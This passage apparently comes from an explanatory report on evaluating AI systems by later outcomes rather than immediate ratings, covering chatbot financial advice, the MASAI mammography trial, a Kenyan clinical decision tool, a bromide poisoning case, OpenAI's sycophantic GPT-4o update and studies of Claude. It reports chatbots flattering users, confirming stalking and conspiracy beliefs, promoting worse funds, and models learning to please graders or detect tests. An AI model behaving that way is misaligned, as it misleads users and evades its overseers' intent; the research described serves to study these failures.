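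The participants' ratings hardly reflected this. When asked whether the advisor understood their needs, they gave the generic advisor 5.76 out of 7 and the personalised one 5.72. Only one of the seven ratings differed significantly. Participants found that the personalised advisor provided more of the financial knowledge they needed. A study of 29 people can miss moderate differences, but these participants did not notice that only one advisor knew their preferences.

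In the personality experiment, participants were more willing to use the extroverted advisor again (5.46 against 4.89), although their rankings were further from the expert's after talking to it. Takayanagi and colleagues do not report the difference in rankings as statistically significant, so it is less certain than the difference in willingness. Participants also reported more emotional trust in the extroverted advisor, but this difference was significant only among those whose preferences both advisors had captured.

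The advisors' language may explain both results. In the transcripts, the extroverted advisor used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one sounded more negative and less certain. If developers used these handover ratings for training instead of, say, the simulated outcomes of purchases, they would reward the extroverted advisor.

Stronger evidence that people follow bad advice comes from an experiment in which one choice was better whatever the market did. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. Each fund took a fixed fee from every deposit and a percentage of the final value.

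Suppose funds A and B track the same index. A takes 1 from each deposit and 4% at the end, while B takes 3 and 1%. If someone deposits 100 at a time, the amount left from each deposit after fees, before any gains or losses, is 99 × 0.96 = 95.04 in A and 97 × 0.99 = 96.03 in B. The index changes both amounts by the same percentage, so B always ends up about 1% ahead. If they deposit 50 at a time, A is better, with 47.04 against 46.53. The better fund can therefore be identified with a little arithmetic, however the index performs.

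Greubel and colleagues told a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini whether to promote the better or the worse fund. The share of participants who chose the better fund was 23.6 percentage points higher than without advice when the chatbot promoted that fund, and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no significant difference. Human advisers who earned a commission also swayed participants, but less strongly. The experiment shows that many people will not catch a bad recommendation, even when they could work out the answer before investing. It did not measure how often an ordinary chatbot recommends a worse product, because the researchers chose which fund the chatbot promoted.

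### When one fact determines the portfolio

A chatbot can have all the relevant facts about a client and make little use of them. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, created 1,000 fictional clients and asked four OpenAI models to build a portfolio for each from the same 20 products and explain their choices.

The profiles varied in age, income, savings, debts, risk tolerance, investment horizon and other characteristics. Ross and Lo chose the combinations so that each characteristic covered its full range and the main numerical ones were almost uncorrelated. This made it possible to separate the effects of age and savings on an adviser's response, for example, which are hard to tell apart in real life because older people tend to have more savings.

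Ross and Lo then fitted simpler statistical models to predict each portfolio from the client's profile, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction. For GPT-4o, the simpler model explained 88% of the variation in how much it recommended clients hold in stocks. Risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight, and all other client characteristics together accounted for 12%.

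| Share of predictive weight on risk tolerance | Stocks | Stocks, with web search | Bonds | Bonds, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

The newer models relied less on risk tolerance, and GPT-5.4 gave the most weight to the client's liquid assets when choosing how much cash to hold. "One size fits none" therefore describes GPT-4o better than GPT-5.4, though risk tolerance still outweighed all other factors combined in GPT-5.4's choice of stocks and bonds.

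A client would struggle to tell from a single answer that a chatbot gives age too little weight. Suppose a 30-year-old with a secure job and a 63-year-old about to retire on small savings both describe themselves as aggressive investors, and a chatbot tells both to put 80% in stocks. The younger client gets a reasonable portfolio, perhaps with an explanation that mentions their age and long horizon, and has no way to see from it that the older client would get the same advice. An experienced adviser who saw the older client's portfolio would probably object to it, but could not tell from one case whether the chatbot had made an isolated mistake or always gave age too little weight.

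Unlike the user who asked for one AI-generated password, an investor could test for the fault by asking again with a different age and comparing the answers. One comparison would not be enough, because a chatbot's answers vary even when the request stays the same. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same request five times, the recommended share of stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. A small difference between two answers may therefore be due to chance, so the investor would have to repeat the test many times.

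Ross and Lo argue that a client's portfolio should not depend almost entirely on the client's stated risk tolerance, because suitability rules also require advisers to consider whether the client can afford losses. They add that people describe their own risk tolerance unreliably, overestimating it when markets are rising. However, they also cite research by Fieberg and colleagues that treats a strong response to stated risk tolerance as broadly appropriate, and they do not claim to know the right portfolio for each client.

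They also did not test human advisers, who may do no better. Earlier research cited in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that human advisers tailor portfolios to their clients only to a limited extent. The fictional profiles may also exaggerate the problem, because combining unrelated characteristics produces some improbable clients.

The models almost never searched the web unless the instructions required it. When they had to search, all four recommended more diversified portfolios, but the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios also became more similar across clients. For GPT-5.4, the average overlap between two clients' portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical.

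Meanwhile, GPT-5.4's explanations improved with search. Two AI models from other companies compared pairs of explanations, one written with search and one without. They preferred the one with search for its depth in 83% of pairs and for its use of current market information in every pair. Search would thus have given a client a less individual portfolio, with an explanation that made it more convincing.

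### What following the advice would do over a lifetime

Choukhmane and colleagues used simulation to estimate the long-term effects of following GPT-5.2's advice. They asked roughly 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22. For each year of a simulated life, they took a request from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, replaced the figures in it with the simulated person's, and sent it to GPT-5.2. The simulated person followed the advice exactly. Random pay changes, job losses and market returns then determined the person's finances for the next year's request.

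The results were mostly favourable. Nearly everyone in the simulation invested in diversified stock funds and had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas more than 20% of the real respondents in every age group had less than that. The recommended share of stocks fell after about age 45, in line with standard theory. But the advice was poor for people who lost their jobs. When income fell by about half, recommended spending fell by a similar proportion, even though the simulated people had savings to draw on.

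How people wrote their requests also affected their wealth. Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation with requests from one group at a time, keeping every pay change and market return the same so that luck could not explain the differences. By age 60, average wealth was $60,000 lower when women wrote the requests than when men did. It was $46,000 lower with requests from people who had got at least one of five financial-literacy questions wrong, and $100,000 lower with requests from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice. These gaps are about 4–6% of wealth.

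Not all of that is a loss. The requests from women and from people with lower financial literacy led to portfolios with fewer stocks and therefore less risk. The chatbots advised people without AI experience to save less, which left them more to spend when they were younger.

But part of the difference between men and women came from the model. When the researchers added "I am a woman" rather than "I am a man" to otherwise identical requests, GPT-5.2 recommended putting about half a percentage point less in diversified stock funds that year. No client would notice the difference, even with both answers side by side.

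Real people follow advice less closely than simulated people do. Choi and colleagues asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio recommended by AI and could revise their own. Although 81% did, on average only about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into their final choices. Which recommendation they happened to see affected how much risk they took but had no detectable effect on their expected return per unit of risk.

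No known study has tracked people long enough to measure how acting on a general-purpose chatbot's financial advice affected their wealth. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with a large European savings bank, but they studied whether customers followed advice from a specialised system. Choi and colleagues cite research in which robo-advisers, which automatically build or manage portfolios, improved diversification and risk-adjusted returns. Those services are designed for investing and often carry out trades themselves, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that only makes suggestions.

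Even a long study with thousands of people would not remove luck entirely. Random assignment would balance personal misfortunes such as job losses across the groups, but all participants would live through the same market. A group whose chatbot recommended more stocks would look well advised after a boom and badly advised after a crash.

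## Breast-screening AI judged by cancers that appear after the scan

In breast screening, researchers can learn within about two years much of what a reading missed, so a trial can wait for the results. Radiologists examine a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and either clear the woman until her next appointment or recall her for more tests. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

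Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, but not all of them result from a radiologist's mistake. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which about 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous scan. In the rest, the signs were weaker or absent, and some of those cancers had probably not yet developed.

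The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared AI-supported reading with ordinary practice in about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden. Its main outcome, set from the start, was the interval cancer rate.

### Handing over the choice of a second reader

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every scan. A meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues suggests that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But it also takes far more work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

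In MASAI, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1–9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists looked at after first reading the scan without the marks. A radiologist always made the final decision, but had instructions to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

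The hospital's image system randomly assigned each scan to AI-supported or standard reading. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did, which could have affected how carefully they read. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so that neither group would get the better readers.

Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 92% of scans went to a single reader. The scans that scored 10 made up about 7% of the total but contained 208 of the 244 cancers found. This count includes only the cancers that radiologists found, so it may overstate how well Transpara sorted the scans. If Transpara gave a low score to a scan with a faint tumour and the only reader cleared it, nobody would know until the woman developed symptoms or came back for her next scan.

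### What the interim reports could measure

The researchers published two interim reports before they had any results on interval cancers. The table gives the AI group's figure first in each pair.

| | First report, 2023 | Second report, 2025 | Final report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 80,020 | 105,915 | 105,915 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.1 v 5.1 | 6.4 v 5.0 | – |
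| Reduction in readings | 44.3% | 44.2% | – |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | – | – | 1.55 v 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | – | – | 80.5% v 73.8% |

The first report was a safety check. The researchers could have stopped the trial if cancer detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000. The detection rate was instead higher than in the standard group, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Lång and colleagues called the procedure safe on this evidence.

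*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported results for all the women. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. The detection rate was 29% higher with AI, and the number of false alarms did not rise significantly.

Detection is a surrogate measure, and earlier technologies had improved it without clearly benefiting women. Tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, finds more cancers, but Lång and colleagues note that nobody has convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers. They also cite a study in which radiologists found 34% more in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, after older detection software was introduced. The increase was not statistically significant, and there was no matching rise in invasive cancers. Some in situ cancers would never cause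 harm in a woman's lifetime, so finding more of them can lead to needless treatment.

### Non-inferiority

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They found 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, or 82 cases against 93 by the published rates. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial therefore did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

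Its main question was less demanding. A non-inferiority trial asks whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin that the researchers fix in advance. In MASAI the margin was 20% more interval cancers, so AI-supported screening would pass if

upper confidence limit of (interval cancer rate with AI ÷ rate without AI) < 1.20.

The upper limit was 1.18, so it passed narrowly. In absolute terms, the best estimate is 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, and the upper limit corresponds to about 32 more.

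The choice of margin is a judgment that no calculation can settle. Lång and colleagues chose 20% by weighing interval cancers against the radiologists' workload. Someone who cared less about workload might have insisted on 10%, which the same data would not have met.

The trial also had to be very large because interval cancers are rare. With half as many women and the same rates, the upper limit would have been about 1.34, well outside the margin. A trial would need over a million women to have an 80% chance of showing that a true 12% reduction was more than luck.

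### Where the higher sensitivity came from

The clearest improvement was in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

Sensitivity was 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5% in the AI group and 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8% in the standard group, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

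Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. This matters because finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity just as much as finding a dangerous one.

Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If most of the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the two numbers should have been much closer. Some of the remaining cancers may have been found years early, which is the purpose of screening. Others might never have caused trouble, and chance may explain part of the gap.

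The types of cancer found suggest that much of the increase was useful. Hernström and colleagues found that the additional invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89) and fewer large ones (38 versus 48), though Gommers and colleagues report these figures only descriptively.

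Later screening rounds could help to settle the question, because if AI found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time. But MASAI covered only one round, and Dr Destounis, a specialist interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), pointed out that nobody yet knows whether the findings will persist. The interval cancer rate is also a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, which would take much longer to count.

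### How old the software was by then

ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, kept developing it while the researchers waited. The regulatory dates below come from the US Food and Drug Administration's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2021) record for the tested version and the agency's letter (2024) about its successor.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2021 | The FDA receives ScreenPoint's application for Transpara 1.7.0 |
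| 12 April 2021 | The first women enter the trial |
| 2 June 2021 | The FDA clears version 1.7.0 |
| 7 December 2022 | The last women enter the trial |
| August 2023 | First interim report |
| 25 November 2024 | The FDA clears version 2.1.0 |
| December 2024 | The last women complete two years of follow-up |
| February 2025 | Second interim report |
| January 2026 | Final report |

The researchers also allowed six months after the follow-up for diagnoses to reach the cancer registry. The results came four years and nine months after the first women enrolled. By then, the tested version was nearly five years old, and its successor had been on the market for about a year. A hospital that waited for the evidence before buying would probably have bought a version the trial had not tested.

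Old scans offer a partial shortcut because their outcomes are already known. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian scans taken between 2009 and 2018. The old version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the new version gave it to 93.5%. For scans that preceded an interval cancer, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. The new version moved 23 of these scans into the top-score group and 24 out of it.

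The new version was better at flagging cancers that radiologists had found without AI, but no better at flagging those they had missed or could not yet see. The study included only 200 interval cancers, so it could have missed a small improvement. Still, anyone who judged the update only by cancers found at screening would have expected more improvement than the interval cancers support. Developers who train a model on an early signal run a similar risk. Cursor, for example, trains its coding model on whether users keep its edits.

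Lång and colleagues planned to store the MASAI scans so that researchers could test later versions of the AI on them. Such tests take far less time than a new trial, but they cannot show how radiologists would have acted on the new scores.

### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics, but similar recovery

Language models can also check a clinician's decisions while the patient is still in the room. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult to do this using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. As the officer fills in the patient's record, the tool shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red warning before continuing but can reject its advice.

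*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. All the clinicians who answered a survey about the tool said it had improved their care. But when staff later called the patients, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

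The tool prevented about one treatment error per 14 visits, while the difference in recovery was about one patient in 200. Many primary care patients get better whatever the treatment, so many errors would not affect how they feel a few days later. The physicians also judged the visits from written records, so clinicians who wrote more complete notes because of the tool might have seemed to make fewer errors without treating anyone differently.

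A later randomised trial with largely independent researchers had a similar result. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers access to the tool. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate reversed direction, with 23% lower odds of failure in the AI group. This difference was not significant either (the interval for the odds ratio was 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment mattered because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic providing 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. If treatment fails more often at such a clinic regardless of clinician, the raw figures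 make the tool look worse than it is.

As in the first study, expert reviewers rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans higher, but patients in both groups were equally satisfied. A patient's rating at handover would therefore not have shown the improvement the reviewers saw, and the outcome after two weeks didn't show it either.

One reason may be that officers often did not take the advice. The experts judged about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only about 20% of them and ignored 23%.

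Two weeks of follow-up may also be too short. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Njeri said that without the tool, the child "would have just gone home". If that had happened, the visit might well have counted as a success after 14 days.

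Hospital admissions and deaths would be more informative outcomes, but the whole trial had only 33, and independent reviewers attributed none to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in such rare events could require more than 100,000 patients. They decided not to extend the trial.

### Why one poisoning gives no rate

People who ask a chatbot for health advice at home usually have no clinician to check the answer, and no researcher calls them two weeks later. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

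He came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating. Doctors worked out the cause with the help of poison control specialists. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

The danger was knowable before he took the first dose. Bromide was common in medicines in the early twentieth century, when it may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions. US regulators later removed it. His doctors thought a medical expert would have been highly unlikely to suggest it as a salt substitute.

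It is less certain what ChatGPT told him, because the doctors never saw the conversation. They suspected that its suggestion referred to other uses of chloride, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5, a model now long out of date, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. When Live Science asked about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* (2025), OpenAI pointed to its terms, which say its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

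The case makes it plausible that a chatbot's answer can contribute to a serious poisoning, but it cannot show how often this happens, because we don't know how many people asked ChatGPT the same question. The case report would be identical whether one in 1,000 of them was poisoned or one in a million. The number of poisonings is also unknown, since other cases may have gone undiagnosed and doctors tend to publish the unusual ones.

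There is no comparison group either. People also got bromide poisoning from supplements and sedatives, and this man had already decided to give up chloride, so he might have found bromide through a web search. To estimate how much risk the chatbot added, researchers would need to know who had asked such questions, what answers they got and what happened to their health. They would also need to compare these people with similar people who had looked for advice elsewhere. The developer may hold the conversations, but it normally lacks the medical records.

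## Thumbs-up ratings at OpenAI and Anthropic: approval at the time and regret afterwards

A chatbot's developer rarely learns how a user's diet or investment turned out, but often learns whether the user liked the answer. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, often before they can know whether it helped. OpenAI used such ratings to train an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, then withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people. Evidence from Claude conversations suggests that asking for ratings later would solve only part of the problem, because some people never notice the harm.

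### Several small changes to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy.

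The update changed several things, including the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal calculated from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes such ratings as a regular part of training, so the update probably increased their influence rather than introducing them.

Thumbs ratings are useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happens in general.

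Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the scores by 0.4 points in favour of flattery. The table applies the formula from the earlier example with drafts A and B to a model that starts out giving both answers equally often, with a very weak penalty (β = 0.1).

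| Changes included | Honest answer's lead | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Under 0.01% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 12% |
| All three | −0.2 | 88% |

A team that tested the changes one at a time would have found almost no flattery. The numbers in this example are invented because OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals or a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". In its first statement, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

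### Why the tests looked good

The new version generally did well on the offline evaluations that OpenAI runs before a release, which measure performance on fixed sets of tasks such as maths, coding and chat. But no test that OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The company had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made them part of the release process. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, rather than with users whom the model might flatter into bad decisions.

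OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared ratings, preferences and usage between a small group of users trying the new version and users of the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. However, the test relied partly on the same kind of thumbs rating as the new reward signal. Training a model to give answers that earn a thumbs-up will probably increase its thumbs-up ratings whether the answers become more useful or only more flattering.

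The clearest warning came from experienced staff whom OpenAI asks to spend time with each new version, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The other tests had given good results, and OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

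The testers look right in hindsight, but OpenAI does not report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If they have such doubts about most updates, blocking releases because of them would stop many good ones.

The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. On Sunday, about three days after beginning the release, OpenAI concluded from feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and restoring the old model could not undo anything they had done on the new one's advice.

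OpenAI then decided to test for sycophancy before each release and to consider blocking a release over problems with the model's behaviour or personality, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help with advice people come to regret, but not with harmful advice they remain happy with.

### Risky conversations that users liked

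Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for both kinds of harm in conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They distinguished three ways in which a conversation could work against a user, and illustrated them with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

- The user may come to believe something false, for example that the land is degraded scrub when it is a forest with endangered species.
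- The user may adopt a value judgment that is not really theirs, for example that economic needs should override conservation.
- The user may act against their own values, for example by submitting a public comment, written by the AI, that misstates their position.

The researchers mainly measured the risk of these outcomes, because a single conversation seldom shows what someone truly values or what they did afterwards. A conversation in which Claude confirms a user's theory about a government plot carries a severe risk of false beliefs, even if the user forgets it the next day. They looked separately for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

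To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts rating a mild conversation as moderate as a success. The later comparison of thumbs ratings depends on the boundary between mild and moderate.

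Among 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, 0.076%, or about one in 1,300, carried a severe risk of false beliefs. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two severe risks were rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

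In these conversations, Claude most often encouraged false beliefs by agreeing with what the user already suspected, and it seldom invented facts. Some users described ordinary events, such as a technical glitch or a post on social media, as evidence that someone was stalking them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". The users then made larger claims, and Claude confirmed those too.

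Signs of actual harm were rarer still. Users had apparently adopted a false belief in roughly 720 conversations (0.048%) and acted against their own values in roughly 270 (0.018%). The researchers found no sign of a distorted value judgment in this sample. These figures probably understate the harm, since someone who follows bad advice may never return to the conversation to mention it.

### Ratings after the harm

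Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each type of risk or harm, they compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations:

| | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments against the user's own values | Above average | Well below average |
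| Actions against the user's own values | Above average | Well below average |

Unlike the December sample, the rated conversations contained signs of distorted value judgments. They cover about a year rather than a week, and people may be more likely to leave a rating when something has gone wrong.

The low ratings for actions fit what users wrote. Some regretted sending a partner, relative or former partner a message that Claude had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users had already seen the result when they came back, so any rating they gave then would have been hindsight feedback.

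Some users who had adopted false beliefs had ended relationships, sent angry messages or prepared public announcements because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed. The consequences included financial losses, legal trouble and isolation, yet most of these users still believed the theory, and some thanked Claude. They would probably give another thumbs-up if asked to rate the conversation later.

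How much a delay helps therefore depends on how many people notice the harm. Suppose 80 of 100 users approve of an answer that confirms a false belief, and 60 of 100 would approve of an accurate one. If a share q of the 80 satisfied users later notice the harm and change their minds, 80 × (1 − q) still approve. The accurate answer comes out ahead only if

80 × (1 − q) < 60, or q > 25%.

q may be close to 100% for a text message that starts an argument, but close to zero for a belief that leads the user to dismiss every objection. In the second case, waiting another year would not help, and a developer would need a way to judge the outcome without asking the user.

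### Were the ratings really about the harm?

The method partly produces the contrast in the table. The researchers often identified harmful actions by expressions of regret, and a person who has just written that they regret following Claude's advice is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. They also counted statements such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs of a false belief, and these tend to come from satisfied users. People who regretted an action without saying so don't appear in either group. The ratings show that users can approve of a conversation that misled them, but they can't be used to measure how often regret follows bad advice.

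It is unclear how much the risky behaviour itself raised the ratings of risky conversations. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated one in which Claude disagreed. Someone who asks for confirmation of a theory may rate generously whatever the answer. The researchers found the same pattern in every topic, so it does not arise merely because people rate conversations about relationships more highly than those about software. Only an experiment that randomly gave users different answers could measure the effect of the behaviour itself.

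Some of the approval may also be reasonable. A person who is short of time and asks for a ready-made message may be glad of it and never have cause to regret it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a robust wish to leave decisions to someone else. They also cite randomised trials in which Kirk and colleagues and Luettgau and colleagues measured the psychological effects of repeated conversations with AI. Neither group found a discernible long-term benefit for well-being, so the approval is not good evidence of lasting help.

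The people who leave ratings may also change over time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risks rose during the study, particularly from about June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models caused this. Another possibility is that better models make fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people leave a thumbs-down for those mistakes and risky conversations become a larger share of the rated ones. A developer who trained on the ratings would then give risky conversations more influence without deciding to.

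### What a preference model rewarded

Developers do not have to reward thumbs ratings directly. They can train a preference model (called a reward model in the opening section) on comparisons that also cover honesty and safety. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would still favour the risky ones.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 imaginary conversations in which the user's last message invited a risky answer, for instance by asking Claude to confirm a claim or make a decision. The researchers kept the 360 that most often drew risky answers from a model instructed to give them. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and Opus 4.5 classified every answer as risky or not.

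The preference model scored the answers, and the researchers looked at which one scored highest among N of them, for N up to 32. This method, best-of-N sampling, imitates training without changing the model, and a larger N corresponds to stronger training. For comparison, they used one imaginary preference model that always chose a risky answer if there was one, and another that always avoided risky answers if it could. If a share p of the answers to a prompt are risky and each answer is an independent draw, these two end up with a risky answer with probability

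1 − (1 − p)ᴺ and pᴺ.

With p = 50% and four answers to choose from, the figures are already 94% and 6%. With 32 answers, they are practically 100% and 0%. If the preference model's scores did not depend on the risk, the figure would stay at about 50% however many answers there were.

The real preference model behaved much like this last one. Stronger selection did not substantially change the share of risky answers. So the bias in users' ratings does not necessarily carry over to a preference model with broader aims, but this model did not correct it either. On prompts like these, it would do little to counteract a second reward signal that favoured flattery. OpenAI's primary reward signal apparently limited sycophancy until the other changes weakened that signal.

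The prompts were artificial and chosen to provoke risky answers, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. The classifier was also unreliable. It sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference, and sometimes accepted the same advice once the answer included a phrase such as "but you know best". The researchers warn that, because of this noise, the true effect may be smaller than the measured one.

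### Learning what the grader wants

Training may make a model flattering simply by making flattering phrases more likely, without the model representing anyone's approval as a goal. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. The grader is whatever scores the model's work, such as a reward model or an automated test.

The two are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. If the developer wants honest answers and the grader rewards them, a model that follows the developer and a model that follows the grader will both be honest. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described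 a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, and a developer that prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second copy.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be zero if the documents had only reminded both copies that comprehensions exist, and negative if the model followed the developer.

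Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier but less reliable. In some tests that did this, a model recognised that it was being tested and chose the user's preference because it expected the real grader to reward that.

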